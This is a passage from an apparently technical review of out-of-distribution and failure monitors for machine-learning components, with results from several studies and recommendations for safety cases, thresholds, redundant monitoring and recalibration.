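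The goal also affects which detector ranks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors, including Mahalanobis distance but not a neighbour score, and found that the ranking for detecting errors differed from the ranking for detecting OOD images. An engineer who chooses k or the metric by AUROC on OOD images might therefore miss the setting that detects the most errors.

Removing misclassified images from the training data used to build a monitor may help it catch more errors. Doing so raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% for a detector that draws boxes around familiar representations, while precision stayed at about 68%. The same change is easy to make to a neighbour score's reference set, but Guérin and colleagues did not test it.

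The source-code study shows how much a system might gain by refusing to classify distant inputs. Its fine-tuned CodeBERT classifier was 61.4% accurate overall and 53.4% accurate on the 40% of inputs farthest from the training data. Rejecting that 40% would raise accuracy on the remaining inputs to about 67%. The paper compares the 53.4% with 71.6% in its "safe zone", which contains only the nearest 30% of inputs.

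The labels of the neighbours can also help predict errors. The study ranked samples of repaired code, which the classifier might wrongly flag as vulnerable, by how close they were to vulnerable training examples compared with repaired ones. The false-positive rate rose from 9.4% in the lowest-risk tenth to 58.8% in the highest. The ordinary neighbour score does not use these labels, so an input between two classes can have a low novelty score even when the classifier is likely to misclassify it.

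### Tests on realistic tasks

Several studies have tested monitors on tasks that resemble real use, but none of those below reports results from a monitor in live service.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether a neighbour score could detect when an object detector had missed a person. The detector, YOLOv8, found 64.3% of the people in a set of everyday photographs. The monitor measured distances to training images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone, using k = 5 and normalized vectors. In the images that the monitor accepted at a 5% false alarm rate, YOLOv8 found 65.1% of the people, barely more than without the monitor. The score's AUROC for separating images with missed people from the others was 0.543. A network trained on labelled examples of such misses raised the share of people found to 84.5%.

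The neighbour score did somewhat better on six sets of unusual images, such as sketches, tattoos and scenes in bad weather. On average, it raised the share of people found from 29.1% to 32.8%, compared with 34.2% for the trained network. It did better than the trained network on sketches and handmade objects. This suggests that distance is a better guide to errors when they come from real novelty. But all the monitors accepted images in which YOLOv8 missed about two thirds of the people. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of 85% for novel images as well, which its results contradict.

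Zimmermann and colleagues tested only one value of k and one metric. Park and colleagues compared two distance methods for predicting whether a robot would fail. The robot ran OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, and completed 51% of a set of simulated tasks. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes accepted, with the spread over three runs. Random guessing would score 0.5.

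| Detector | Tasks seen in training | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance to neighbours | 0.758 ± 0.060 | 0.639 ± 0.080 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.670 ± 0.038 | 0.513 ± 0.064 |

The neighbour score did better in both columns, but three runs with this much variation are weak evidence about the size of the gap. Both detectors did worse on unseen tasks. A likely reason is that an unseen task looks novel even when the robot performs it well, so novelty no longer separates success from failure. The false alarm guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which may not hold on new tasks.

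In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images taken during landing. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range. Another checked image statistics such as brightness and saturation. The third compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections. None was a neighbour score, but the paper puts neighbour scores in the same category as the third monitor.

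The network made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 synthetic test images. The table, calculated from their results, shows how much each monitor helped.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
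| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected about half of the errors but also 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%. The internal-feature monitor achieved most of this reduction while rejecting about a quarter as many images. Dario and colleagues conclude that current monitors leave the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

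The ranking of the monitors changed when the images were corrupted. With moderate random noise, the image-statistics monitor rejected every image and so caught every error, while the internal-feature monitor caught 6% of errors. With moderate frosted blur, each monitor caught about 16% of errors. A monitor that works best on ordinary images can therefore be the worst choice when the camera is faulty.

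Woodland and colleagues applied Mahalanobis distance to the internal features of a network that outlines the liver in MRI scans. They first reduced the number of dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, and report high performance at detecting out-of-distribution scans with little computation. Discarding the low-variance directions is nearly the opposite of whitening, which gives them more weight, so the method's success depends on out-of-distribution scans differing along the directions that remain.

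### What a safety case should contain

A safety case is the documented evidence and structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Hodge and colleagues describe how engineers derive requirements for each machine-learning component from the hazards it could contribute to, then collect evidence that the component meets them. Someone must approve the case before deployment, and the engineers must maintain it while the system operates.

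Dario and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) emphasises the need for OOD monitoring. EASA also asks developers to define the conditions under which a machine-learning component is meant to work, such as the environment, location and time of day. Neither point determines which k, metric or threshold to use, so the applicant has to justify those choices with evidence about the particular system.

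The recommendations from Hodge and colleagues cover OOD detection as a whole. For a neighbour score, they imply that the safety case should specify exactly which detector the engineers tested. Before the final test, the engineers should fix the encoder version, reference set, metric, k and threshold. They should also fix the settings of any approximate search library, since a missed neighbour changes the score.

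Hodge and colleagues recommend that independent testers verify the model on data that its developers have not used. For a novelty monitor, those data should include hazards that were not used to choose k or the metric. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of inputs from one hazard, the testers need 299 independent examples of that hazard, with no misses.

Testing the detector over a range of settings shows whether the safety claim depends heavily on the exact settings chosen. Suppose the final detector uses k = 50 and detects 90% of fogged images. If detection stays between 88% and 91% for every k from 20 to 100, the exact value of k matters little. If detection falls to 60% at k = 40, a small change in the reference set might cause a similar drop. The safety case should report these results separately for each hazard.

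The choice of threshold needs its own justification. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tuned thresholds for 24 monitors, including Mahalanobis detectors but no neighbour scores. They tested each monitor against nine hazards, such as unfamiliar classes, blur and images altered to cause errors. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the hazard being tested, but engineers cannot do this for a hazard they have not foreseen. Adding the other eight hazards to the tuning data gave no advantage over using only the network's correct and incorrect answers to familiar images.

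The tuning criterion can also produce an unusable monitor. In 116 of 864 experiments, the threshold that maximized the F1 score, which combines precision and the share of errors caught, rejected every test image. Conformal calibration avoids this by fixing the false alarm rate, but the safety case must still show that the chosen rate is tolerable and that enough hazards trigger an alarm.

Hodge and colleagues also recommend redundant monitoring, because even a monitor that is right 99% of the time can miss serious failures. If two monitors each detect 61.5% of novel inputs and their misses are independent, together they detect 85%. If their false alarms are also independent, the combined false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.8%.

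Two neighbour scores with different values of k would be far from independent monitors, because feature collapse in their shared encoder would make both miss the same inputs. A second monitor should therefore use different information, such as another encoder, basic image statistics or a separate sensor. The source-code study proposes using CodeBERT to check a much larger language model. As inputs moved farther from CodeBERT's training data, the language model's accuracy fell from 68% to 54%, but its average confidence fell only from 81% to 78%. CodeBERT's distances therefore gave some warning of lower accuracy that the model's own confidence largely did not, although they ranked individual errors only slightly better than chance.

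When the operating conditions change, Hodge and colleagues advise updating the model, the detector and the safety case together. Even a small update to the encoder can change every distance used in a neighbour score. Engineers must then re-encode the familiar inputs, recalibrate the threshold and repeat the hazard tests. They can do this only if they kept the original inputs, and privacy rules may prevent them from keeping medical scans. If they kept only the old vectors, they need to collect a new reference set.

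Between updates, engineers can check the calibration by counting alarms. If the false alarm rate is really 5%, 10,000 independent familiar inputs should produce about 500 alarms, with a standard deviation of 22. Chance variation in a set of 999 calibration inputs could plausibly move the expected number to 430 or 570, but a sustained count of 800 would suggest that the inputs have changed. A normal count would not show that the monitor still detects novel inputs, so the engineers should also regularly test it on a fixed set of known hazards.
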